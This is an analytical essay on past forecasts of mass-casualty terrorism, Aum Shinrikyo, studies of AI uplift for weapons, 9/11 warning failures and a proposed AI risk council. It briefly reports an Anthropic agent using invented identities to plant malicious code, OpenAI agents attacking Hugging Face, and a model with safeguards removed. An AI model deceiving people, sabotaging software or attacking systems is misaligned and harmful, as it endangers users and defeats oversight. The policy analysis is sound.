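Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that if the world did not change course, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within ten years was more likely than not. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in nonproliferation and national security. On average, they saw a 29% chance of an attack with a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world by 2015. Their averages were 33% for a major biological attack, 31% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, told Congress he put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year.

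Lugar's report also put the chance of at least one of the four kinds of attack at up to 70%. The median answers were 20% each for nuclear, biological and chemical attacks and 40% for a radiological one. If the four risks were independent, the combined chance would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6), or about 69%. They probably weren't, because a group able to mount one attack would be more likely than most to manage another. That would lower the combined figure, though not below the 40% for a radiological attack alone.

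Terrorists later used chemical weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said the victims died from the blasts, not the chlorine. The Islamic State used chlorine dozens of times and made low-concentration mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. Western governments blamed the Syrian state, not terrorists, for the deadliest chemical attack of those years, at Ghouta in 2013. No terrorist set off a nuclear weapon or caused mass deaths with a biological or radiological one.

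A decade without a nuclear attack doesn't refute the 29% forecast from Lugar's experts, because that forecast left a 71% chance of no attack. A sceptic who thought such an attack practically impossible would have put that chance near 100%, so the outcome was only about 1.4 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the experts'. The higher estimates fare worse. At Garwin's 20% a year, the chance of no nuclear explosion in a Western city from 2007 to 2026 was 0.8 to the power of 19, or about 1.4%.

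### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had most of the resources that terrorists usually lack, including tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars from their donations, and scientists from good universities. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming, and he wanted weapons that could kill vast numbers of people.

The cult's biologists spent several years trying to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but as far as investigators could establish, they made nobody seriously ill. The anthrax they released in 1993 was a harmless strain from an animal vaccine. The cult's chemists got further. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, and the cult was building a plant to make sarin by the ton. On New Year's Day 1995, a newspaper reported traces of sarin near Aum's compound, and the cult got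 rid of most of its stock. That March, expecting a police raid, Asahara ordered an attack on the Tokyo subway at a few days' notice. The chemists had time to make only a small, impure batch, which killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital.

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult. They concluded that its biological programme had failed and that its chemical programme had been more capable than the subway attack suggested. They also thought the police had been remarkably slow to pursue the cult. People often cite Aum as evidence that even rich, educated terrorists cannot build a weapon of mass destruction, and the biological programme supports that reading. The chemical programme is less reassuring, because a newspaper story and the fear of a raid held it back in its last months.

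### What stopped such groups

Aum's biologists had textbooks and equipment, but they lacked tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. By contrast, the FBI concluded that a leading anthrax researcher at an American government laboratory, acting alone, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Even so, the letters killed five people, about a tenth as many as a gunman with no such training killed at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

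A group without such a person can recruit several people with parts of the skill, but must then organise them. Danzig and colleagues found that Aum's rigid hierarchy helped it start and fund weapons programmes, but also distorted their development and how members judged their progress. A larger team is also harder to hide. CSIS points out that extensive experiments expose a group to surveillance and infiltration, so the testing that would build its skill might also lead the police to it.

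Most terrorist groups never develop weapons of mass destruction because they don't want to. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. Guns and bombs are cheap and they work, whereas a new weapon that fails wastes a group's money and embarrasses it. Even very violent organisations don't want to infect their own supporters. Cults like Aum are exceptions, as are people who want society to collapse.

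In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), John Mueller listed 20 things that terrorists would have to get right to build and use a nuclear bomb. He calculated that if they had an even chance at each, their chance of success would be about one in a million. Like the 70% in Lugar's report, this figure depends on treating separate events as independent, and here that assumption makes the danger look smaller. A group competent enough to get through the first ten steps would probably have better than even odds on the rest.

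### Inflated threat or successful prevention

There are two main explanations for why the predicted attacks did not happen. One is that the threat was exaggerated, and the other is that it was real and governments averted it.

Some of the intelligence behind the fear was poor. At the meeting that alarmed Cheney, Osama bin Laden told one of the Pakistani scientists that he had fissile material, but he had very likely bought radioactive waste. The scientist showed him only a sketch of a bomb. A computer that a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought in Kabul contained an al-Qaeda memo setting aside $2,000–4,000 to start a chemical and biological programme. The Bush administration nevertheless went to war with Iraq in 2003 partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, but he turned out not to have them. The war and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000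 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. Experts can also overestimate a threat without being dishonest. Lugar surveyed people who had made their careers in preventing such attacks, and they may well have rated the danger higher than other experts would.

Defenders of the forecasts can reply that the warnings were conditional. Allison wrote about the path the world was on in 2004. In *World at Risk* (2008), a commission set up by Congress judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless governments acted urgently. Governments did secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union and elsewhere, and the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 ended al-Qaeda's attempt to set up an anthrax laboratory there. But neither Allison nor the commission said in advance how much action would be enough to make the forecast no longer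 apply, so a defender can credit prevention whenever no attack occurs.

Evidence about the stage at which attempts ended would help separate the two explanations. If prevention is the main explanation, police and soldiers should have broken up projects that were well advanced. If the threat was inflated, there should have been few serious projects, and most should have failed on their own. Court records, captured documents and interviews with former members provide some of this evidence, but only for a handful of groups. Agencies have reason to publicise the plots they stop, and much of what they know is secret. Nobody can count the people who considered an attack and gave up before doing anything illegal.

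The Islamic State offers another test, because prevention was weak in the territory it held. At its height the group had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's, and no police force was looking for its workshops. It still made only crude chemical weapons, which suggests that the difficulty of making them was itself a serious obstacle. The test is imperfect, since an American-led air strike killed one of the group's chemical weapons experts in January 2015.

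The answer probably differs by weapon. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without fissile material, so guarding that material is a plausible reason why no terrorist has one. Aum failed with biological weapons despite lax policing, which suggests that it lacked the skill. The sceptics' explanation is therefore less reassuring about AI than it sounds. If terrorists failed because they didn't know how to do the work, a technology that taught them could remove their main obstacle, and a quarter of a century without an attack would be weak evidence about the next decade. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

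### Whether AI removes the obstacles

AI might affect skill, organisation and secrecy together. If a person can use a model to find out why an experiment failed, they may need fewer expert accomplices, and a smaller group is easier to hide. But using a closed model, which runs on the developer's computers, makes secrecy harder because the developer can monitor the user's questions and suspend the account. The developer can't do this when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer. AI affects motive least, but it could help people who already want mass death and have lacked the means.

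The best evidence on skill comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

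In a post hoc analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with AI having reduced the chance of success and with AI having more than doubled it. Too few people in either group finished for the main outcome to narrow this range. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of producing a statistically significant result.

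The participants worked between June and August 2025, using the models of that time. Newer models are more capable, and people have more practice using them. In June 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI warned that some systems outperformed virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures. But the models in the trial had also done well on written biology tests, and they didn't clearly help beginners with laboratory work. Better test scores are therefore a reason to repeat the experiment, but they can't reliably predict its result. By early October 2026 no comparable laboratory trial with that year's models had appeared.

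In the meantime, developers make their own judgements. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each added stronger safeguards to a new model because they could not rule out that it would help people with little training make a biological weapon. Anthropic was more definite in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), its report on the abilities and risks of two later models. It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning that the model can significantly improve their chance of completing a harmful task. It also judged that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

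Anthropic's warning doesn't contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues tested novices and the warning concerns people with money and organisation. Aum was such a group, and its biologists might have benefited greatly from expert advice. Still, a developer that assesses its own product has a commercial reason to find it safe enough to sell, and perhaps another to make it sound powerful. Nobody can test Anthropic's conclusion directly, because that would mean letting a well-funded group try to build a weapon.

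Most other tests don't include laboratory work, although Aum's difficulties began when its members tried to carry out their plans. A 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest found that AI made no statistically significant difference to the quality of plans for a biological attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts this with a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI could speed up terrorists' work by helping with failed experiments. The paper notes that the two used different methods and measured different outcomes, and it predicts that AI-assisted planning will lower the barriers further. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which non-experts also wrote plans, most of them for hypothetical attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

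Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested whether more than 130 AI models would refuse hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). One complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail. An open-weight model from Meta scored 97 out of 100, but a version with its safeguards removed scored about 3. The group says the test measures what a model provides, not whether a person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists were using these models.

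### What terrorists do with AI

Terrorists are using AI for other things. CSIS expects it to matter most for propaganda, recruitment and the support work that keeps an organisation going. A group can now produce videos in many languages without translators or a media team, and AI can write convincing appeals for fake charities. CSIS expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. It does not expect a large increase in sophisticated operations, because AI cannot replace trust between members or experience under stress. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, similarly find that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap and reliable technology.

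The most detailed account from inside a terrorist group suggests that terrorists already use AI for more than propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. They told her that the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn how to arm drones. In Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, a former commander says AI was appealing because trial and error can kill you. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but bomb-making is also practical work, and experienced fighters thought AI had helped them with it. Their accounts can't show how many attacks would have failed without AI.

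An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about equally important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. That is sensible for anyone trying to prevent the next attack, but less persuasive for catastrophic risk, since even a much deadlier truck bomb would kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

### A forecast of the first major attack

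In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center made a new forecast, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has failed or a disaster has happened, then work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. Here the disaster is a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and the decisions are those of AI developers, distributors and governments. The study ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

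Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author, explained the reasoning in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model, because a developer that uses every available safeguard can make a closed model very secure against misuse. He thinks the danger is clearest for cyberattacks, since recent models are exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities, and less certain for biology and chemistry. A cyberattacker also needs no laboratory, and so would not face the obstacle that defeated Aum's biologists.

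Scenarios like these can mislead. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn that people who use fictional scenarios to make predictions often stop asking how probable an event is and ask only whether it is possible. Vice President Cheney's rule about a 1% chance had the same defect. Falsifiable predictions partly remedy this because critics can check them. For example, Casper's expectation would be wrong if the first major attack depended on a closed model with state-of-the-art safeguards. He also expects open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by about Christmas 2026.

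Other parts of the forecast are harder to test. Casper says that something will eventually happen, which no period without an attack can disprove, and predictions about how an attack will unfold can't be tested unless one occurs. Investigators would also have to decide whether AI had enabled an attack or the attacker had merely consulted a chatbot. Casper cites the November 2025 attack near Delhi's Red Fort, in which a car bomb killed people. He says people involved in the attack consulted AI models about poisons such as ricin. According to CSIS, the Indian charge sheet reportedly mentions YouTube and ChatGPT as sources of advice on making a rocket.

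The threshold for a major attack is also far lower than the forecasts of 2004 and 2005 implied. The pre-mortem counts any terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Aum's subway attack would probably have met the injury threshold, and the anthrax letters, which killed five people, would have met the damage threshold by the FBI's estimate. The Harvard researchers could therefore be right about the first major AI-enabled attack even if it did far less harm than Allison feared.

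## Acting on warnings: the lesson drawn from 9/11

The experts in Senator Lugar's survey were looking ten years ahead, whereas officials in Washington in the summer of 2001 were reading reports that al-Qaeda would attack within weeks. Many of them believed the reports, but the attack still surprised them. People who want governments to act on early signs of danger from AI often cite that summer, though at least one critic thinks they draw the wrong lesson from it.

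### What the 9/11 Commission found

The fullest account is *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the bipartisan 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. The title quotes George Tenet, the CIA director. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, the President's Daily Brief carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden. On 28 June Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote that a major attack was likely in July. The Navy's Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen, and the United States and its partners launched operations involving 20 countries against al-Qaeda cells.

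Most of the reports that named a place pointed overseas, and the government did far less at home. When the CIA briefed domestic agencies on 5 July, attendees understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices. On 6 August the President's Daily Brief included an article on bin Laden's determination to strike in the United States. It was the 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda and the first about an attack at home, but it did not lead to any meeting of the National Security Council or its counterterrorism group. The Commission concluded that foreign intelligence agencies were watching for threats abroad and domestic agencies for signs of cells already in the country, so nobody was looking for foreigners coming to attack targets inside the United States.

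In July an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, sent headquarters a memo about the number of people "of investigative interest" attending local flight schools. He suspected that bin Laden was sending them, and he recommended that the FBI list the country's flight schools and contact them. The managers he addressed it to did not see the memo until after the attacks. The agent was worried about bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots, though his memo is now often cited as an ignored warning. The Commission did not believe that acting on it would have uncovered the plot, though doing so might have made the FBI take its next case more seriously.

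That case concerned Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him in August for overstaying his visa. An FBI supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the agent there replied that this was not going to happen. Tenet heard about the arrest on 23 August, in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as an FBI case and did not mention it to the White House. The FBI's acting director did not learn of the arrest until 11 September.

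The most serious missed chances involved two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA had tracked them to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and then lost them. The 9/11 Commission counted four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have renewed the search:

- In January, a source identified another man at the Malaysian meeting as a leader of the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*. This made Mihdhar look more suspicious, but the CIA neither resumed the search nor told the FBI.
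- In May, a CIA official reread cables showing that Mihdhar had an American visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. He did not try to find out whether either man was in the country.
- In June, FBI agents investigating the *Cole* bombing met a CIA analyst who knew about the visa. Nobody asked him about it and he did not volunteer it. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.
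- In August, an FBI analyst whom a colleague had asked to review the cables in her free time realised what they meant. The next day the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had entered the country. A second analyst asked the FBI's New York office to find him, but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days. The office gave it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

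The Commission thought a bigger effort might have found both men, who were using their real names, but investigators would have needed luck as well as skill.

*Foresight-and Hindsight*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, sorts what went wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Most of the missed chances were failures of management. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests, with no attending physician to make them work as a team. In December 1998 Tenet wrote a memo declaring "We are at war", but the head of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA, and CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else. On capabilities, the government relied on institutions left over from the Cold War. Air defence planners, for example, considered hijacked planes only if they came from overseas.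 On policy, officials under both Clinton and Bush found an invasion of Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases, practically inconceivable. The Commission observed that a major effort is hardest to mount while a problem still seems minor.

Several officials had imagined aircraft as weapons before 9/11. People often forget this when they recall the failure of imagination, which is the failure they remember best. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The following year, aviation security analysts considered a suicide hijacking and judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

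After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies developed a routine for turning such ideas into action. Analysts would work out how a surprise attack might happen, list the signs that would come before it, collect intelligence on those signs and prepare defences. But the Commission found no evidence that the agencies regularly used this method against al-Qaeda, except to study its efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had applied it to hijacked aircraft, the Commission believed, it would soon have seen that terrorists needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and that flight training was therefore an obvious sign to watch for.

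### Why warnings are hard to read

The Commission took its caution about hindsight from Roberta Wohlstetter, whose *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) separates signals from noise. A signal is a clue that points to a particular danger, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information around it. American intelligence had plenty of signals before Pearl Harbor, but they came with many more reports that pointed elsewhere. Before a disaster, each clue fits several explanations, so the signals are much easier to pick out afterward, when people know which disaster to look for.

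In 2001 there were so many warnings that any single one was hard to pick out. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. The Commission could not say for certain that the dramatic reports of that summer were about the 9/11 plot.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that some intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is ambiguous, leaders have to decide before it is complete, and every remedy has drawbacks. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms, so people learn to ignore it. In May 1973 Israel mobilised at considerable expense when Egypt seemed about to attack, but no attack came. That October, Israeli intelligence mistook similar preparations for an exercise,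 and Egypt attacked.

Events after 9/11 support Betts. In December 2009 a Nigerian passenger tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. The CIA and the new National Counterterrorism Center already had information about him, and President Obama, quoted by the House Intelligence Committee, blamed a failure to integrate and understand it. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, testimony to Congress, had predicted that intelligence agencies would surely fail again. It welcomed more imagination but added that good intelligence also depends on common sense, street patrols and a sensible allocation of resources. Some failures are inevitable, but agencies can make them less frequent, and several of the failures of 2001 look avoidable even by Betts's standard.

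### Easterly's council

From 2021 to 2025, Jen Easterly led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks. In August 2026 she applied the lesson of 9/11 to AI in an essay for *The New York Times*, which the Oman Observer republished as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She argues that signs of danger from AI already exist, but institutions discount such signs because acting before the danger is certain seems costly or alarmist. She concludes that someone has to assemble the signs and force a decision while the evidence is still incomplete.

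Her evidence includes the July attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. She thinks people find these incidents easy to dismiss because neither did serious harm. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, meaning an incident serious enough to show a danger but too small to be the catastrophe itself. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) complained that hardly anyone had treated the attack as a scandal.

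Easterly wants the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would meet the government's top intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities. They would cover both open-weight and closed models, and use intelligence about developers in China and elsewhere. They would ask what dangerous but plausible explanation might fit the evidence, and what the government should do now if it were true.

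Each meeting would produce a classified assessment setting out the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for the response. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or alert the president to the gravest risks. Easterly thinks this needs no new agency or statute. Her model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which her old agency persuaded rival technology companies to share information about threats. She concedes that it lacked a regular schedule and the power to make things happen.

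Putting one official in charge would address a failure of 2001, when Clarke's counterterrorism group discussed the warnings throughout the summer but nobody told the domestic agencies what to do about them. The official's power over AI companies is less certain, because without a new statute, testing a company's unreleased model might require the company's consent.

The classified assessment could repeat a mistake from the summer of 2001, when nearly all the warnings stayed secret. The Commission found one period before 9/11, the last weeks of 1999, when the whole government seemed to act together. Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda plotters, and an American customs agent had caught Ahmed Ressam with explosives apparently meant for Los Angeles airport. The arrests were on the evening news, and local police and airport managers received information they had never seen before. An AI council would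 need some secrecy, since publishing an unrepaired software flaw helps attackers. It would also need a way to warn people without security clearances, such as those who run a hospital's computers.

### The House review

The House Intelligence Committee released its review of the Commission's report on 31 August 2026 in Shanksville, Pennsylvania, where one of the four hijacked planes crashed. The review, led by members of both parties, repeats the Commission's advice to make imagination routine, with lists of warning signs and "red teams" that plan attacks from the enemy's point of view.

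Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told the committee that AI presents a challenge similar to the one the government failed to meet before 9/11. Officials then did not take seriously a threat that fell outside their categories, and the relevant information was scattered among agencies. AI is now advancing faster than institutions are adapting, he said, and private companies hold the most important information. In 2001, by contrast, the CIA and FBI already had the clues about Mihdhar and Hazmi between them and needed only to share them. The government may have no clues about a dangerous AI system unless a company provides them, and OpenAI itself took days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

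The eleventh of the committee's 20 recommendations is to address "Black Swan" risks from AI. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term for rare events with enormous consequences that almost nobody expected. The committee, however, applies it to a danger that experts have feared for decades, a terrorist group with a weapon of mass destruction, and adds that AI could make such a weapon much easier to develop. The recommendation does not mention loss of control. The committee says there is no single approach, and advises intelligence agencies and policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from rogue actors. It also wants the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster.

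Gizmodo could not find a specific measure in the review that might prevent an AI disaster. That is fair criticism of the eleventh recommendation, but the thirteenth would help anyone who has to judge warnings. The House Intelligence Committee points out that agencies study their failures more systematically than their successes, and it wants them to examine when and why they were right. An agency that studies only disasters will find warning signs before every one of them, but it will not learn how often the same signs appeared and no disaster followed.

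### Lawson's opposite lesson

Sean Lawson, who has written a book on exaggerated fears of cyberattack, argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026) that officials before 9/11 had too much imagination. After the Cold War, he writes, the American national security community became obsessed with new technological threats, especially chemical and biological terrorism and attacks through computer networks. The security writer Winn Schwartau had been warning of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" since 1991. Lawson argues that officials imagined so many exotic dangers that they did not know which to concentrate on, and that this distracted them from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism.

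Lawson took part in some of this work. As an intern at a nonproliferation centre in California in 1999, he wrote up most of Aum Shinrikyo's attacks for a database, and in September 2001 he was in Washington studying information warfare. The day before Lawson's article appeared, the former Clinton official Philip Bobbitt warned in *The New York Times* of the looming dangers of an AI-designed cyberattack on critical infrastructure and an AI-designed pathogen. Lawson replies that officials were already preoccupied with cyberattacks and bioterrorism at the turn of the century. He considers talk of AI doom the same kind of dangerous distraction.

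The 9/11 Commission provides some support for this. The agencies applied their methods for preventing surprise to al-Qaeda's pursuit of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but neglected the aircraft it used. When the air defence command held exercises on planes as weapons, it sometimes imagined that they were carrying a weapon of mass destruction. The House Intelligence Committee gives a later example of one fear crowding out others, saying that an "understandable myopia" about terrorism drew attention away from hostile states for nearly 20 years.

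Other parts of the record weaken Lawson's argument. The government was at its most alert in December 1999, when many people feared that a programming fault, the "Y2K" bug, would shut down computers at the turn of the millennium. The Commission thought this technological worry helped, because everyone was already on edge when the arrests came, though it considered information sharing at least as important. People who played down catastrophic threats did no better. A few months before the attacks, the man who had been head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999 wrote that redefining counterterrorism as a fight against "catastrophic" or "super" terrorism would be a mistake. He argued that such labels did not describe most of the terrorism that the United States was likely to face, which was right about most attacks but of little help in dealing with those of 11 September.

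Lawson also needs to show that people who worried about biological and cyber threats would otherwise have worked on al-Qaeda. Clarke did ask in mid-2001 to move from counterterrorism to cybersecurity, but he said he asked because he thought the administration wasn't serious about al-Qaeda. The FBI's head of counterterrorism told the Commission that he wished he had had 500 analysts studying the bin Laden threat instead of two. Interest in cyberterrorism can hardly explain so large a shortage.

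### Hindsight and the price of acting

Both Easterly and Lawson choose their examples knowing how events turned out. Easterly cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident, all of which followed warnings. She omits warnings that did not come true, such as Clarke's prediction of a major attack in July 2001. Lawson picks fears that had not come true by 9/11, but the first anthrax letters went out a week later.

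The *Challenger* disaster does support Easterly's point about harmless incidents. Seals on the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights that returned safely, and managers took those flights as evidence that the erosion was tolerable. A developer whose agents escape a test without doing much damage could make the same mistake.

Easterly's claim that institutions ignore warnings because acting is costly doesn't fit 2001 very well. Many of the neglected steps would have taken little time or money. The immigration service took a day to report that Mihdhar had entered the country, and a list of flight schools would have cost the FBI almost nothing. These steps were neglected mainly because they were nobody's job. Cost mattered more for the big decisions, such as changing the country's air defences before anyone had carried out a suicide hijacking. And expensive action might not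 have worked. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented 9/11 even if the government had adopted it immediately.

The history of 2001 is therefore a good argument for a council that ensures easy checks happen, such as asking a developer for an agent's activity logs. It is a much weaker argument for a council that orders disruptive precautions on thin evidence, such as suspending a model that millions of people use. Lawson's objection also has less force against easy checks, because they take little attention from other dangers.

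### Setting the threshold

A council has to decide how suspicious a report must be before it acts. If it sets the threshold low, it will catch more real dangers but raise more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm missed dangers and false alarms each do, and on how many reports are real.

Suppose a council receives 1,000 reports a year. Two are early signs of a serious attack that a full response would prevent, and the other 998 are harmless. A full response, in which a developer pauses a model while the government tests it, costs $10 million. With a strict threshold, the council responds to half the real signs and 1% of the harmless reports, while with a lenient one it responds to 90% and 10%. It could also use the lenient threshold but spend $200,000 checking each report that meets it before responding. Assume that the check rules out 90% of the false alarms and none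 of the real signs. All these numbers are invented.

| Rule | Attacks prevented per year (out of 2) | Full responses to harmless reports | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.0 | 10 | $110 million |
| Lenient | 1.8 | 100 | $1,016 million |
| Lenient, with a check first | 1.8 | 10 | $138 million |

Moving from the strict rule to the lenient one prevents 0.8 more attacks and costs $906 million more each year. The change is worthwhile if the average attack would cause more than about $1.1 billion in damage ($906 million divided by 0.8). Anyone who expects an attack to cause $100 billion in damage should therefore prefer the lenient rule, even though about 98% of its alarms would be false.

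That calculation assumes that officials keep responding to alarms. Under the lenient rule the council would raise about two a week, nearly all of them false, and officials would probably start to ignore some. If they responded to only half, chosen at random, they would prevent 0.9 attacks a year, fewer than under the strict rule and at more than four times the cost. The problem of false alarms that Betts describes can therefore make a more sensitive system less effective.

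Checking first largely avoids the problem. Doctors screen for cancer in much the same way, giving many people a cheap test and a few a biopsy. But the check has to be reliable. In August 2001, FBI headquarters reviewed the evidence on Moussaoui and decided it was too weak to justify asking a court for permission to search his laptop. If the council's check wrongly dismissed four in ten real signs, checking first would prevent about 1.1 attacks a year, hardly more than the strict rule.

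A real AI council could count its false alarms and measure their consequences. It could not easily learn how many real warning signs it was missing, because no AI catastrophe has happened and nobody knows which incidents would come before one. Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so some airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary luggage to test whether screeners notice them. The government could similarly add invented incidents to the council's weekly reports, but this would test the council only on dangers that somebody had already imagined.

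## Coordinating agencies after 9/11 and their proposed AI counterparts

The weekly AI council that Jen Easterly proposes would do for AI what several American agencies already do for terrorism. The government set up those agencies in the first few years after 9/11, each to correct a weakness that the attacks had exposed, and auditors and congressional committees have examined them ever since. The AI versions are only now taking shape. Private companies hold most of the information about dangerous AI, a difficulty that the earlier agencies mostly did not face.

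### What the United States built

Before 2003, customs officers worked for the Treasury, immigration inspectors for the Department of Justice and the Coast Guard for the Department of Transportation. The new Department of Homeland Security put 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees under one secretary, whom Congress could hold responsible for the safety of borders, ports and airports. Congress didn't simplify its own oversight in the same way, and the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees overseeing the department. The department also took over disaster relief, and many critics thought its preoccupation with terrorism contributed to the poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Airport screening is one of the easier parts of its work to test, and in 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

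Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in 2004 to address a different weakness. The head of the CIA had nominally led all the intelligence agencies, but most of their money and staff belonged to the Pentagon. The Director of National Intelligence sets priorities, draws up a joint budget and oversees the President's Daily Brief. However, the law that created the post also protected the authority of the departments that run the agencies. In 2009 the third director, Dennis Blair, claimed the right to choose some of the senior American intelligence representatives abroad. The CIA objected, the White House sided with the agency, and Blair left the following year.

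Congress wrote the National Counterterrorism Center into law in 2004 to help prevent failures like losing track of Mihdhar and Hazmi. Analysts from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies work there together with access to one another's databases, and they keep the government's central list of known and suspected terrorists. The center also draws up joint plans that assign tasks to each agency. It can't direct operations, so the FBI still decides whom to arrest and the military still commands its own raids. This limit keeps the chain of command clear, but the joint plans only work if agencies follow them.

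The centre's worst failure was the attempted bombing of an airliner bound for Detroit in December 2009. A month earlier, the bomber's father had warned officials at the American embassy in Nigeria about his son. The Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 failures in the system and concluded that the centre was not organised adequately for its missions. It also found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying every terrorist threat, although Congress had set up the centre five years earlier to do that.

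Federal agencies also wanted information from local police. In April 2001 an Oklahoma state trooper had given Hazmi a speeding ticket without knowing that the CIA had once followed him. States and cities therefore set up fusion centres, offices where local police and federal analysts exchange information. There are now about 80.

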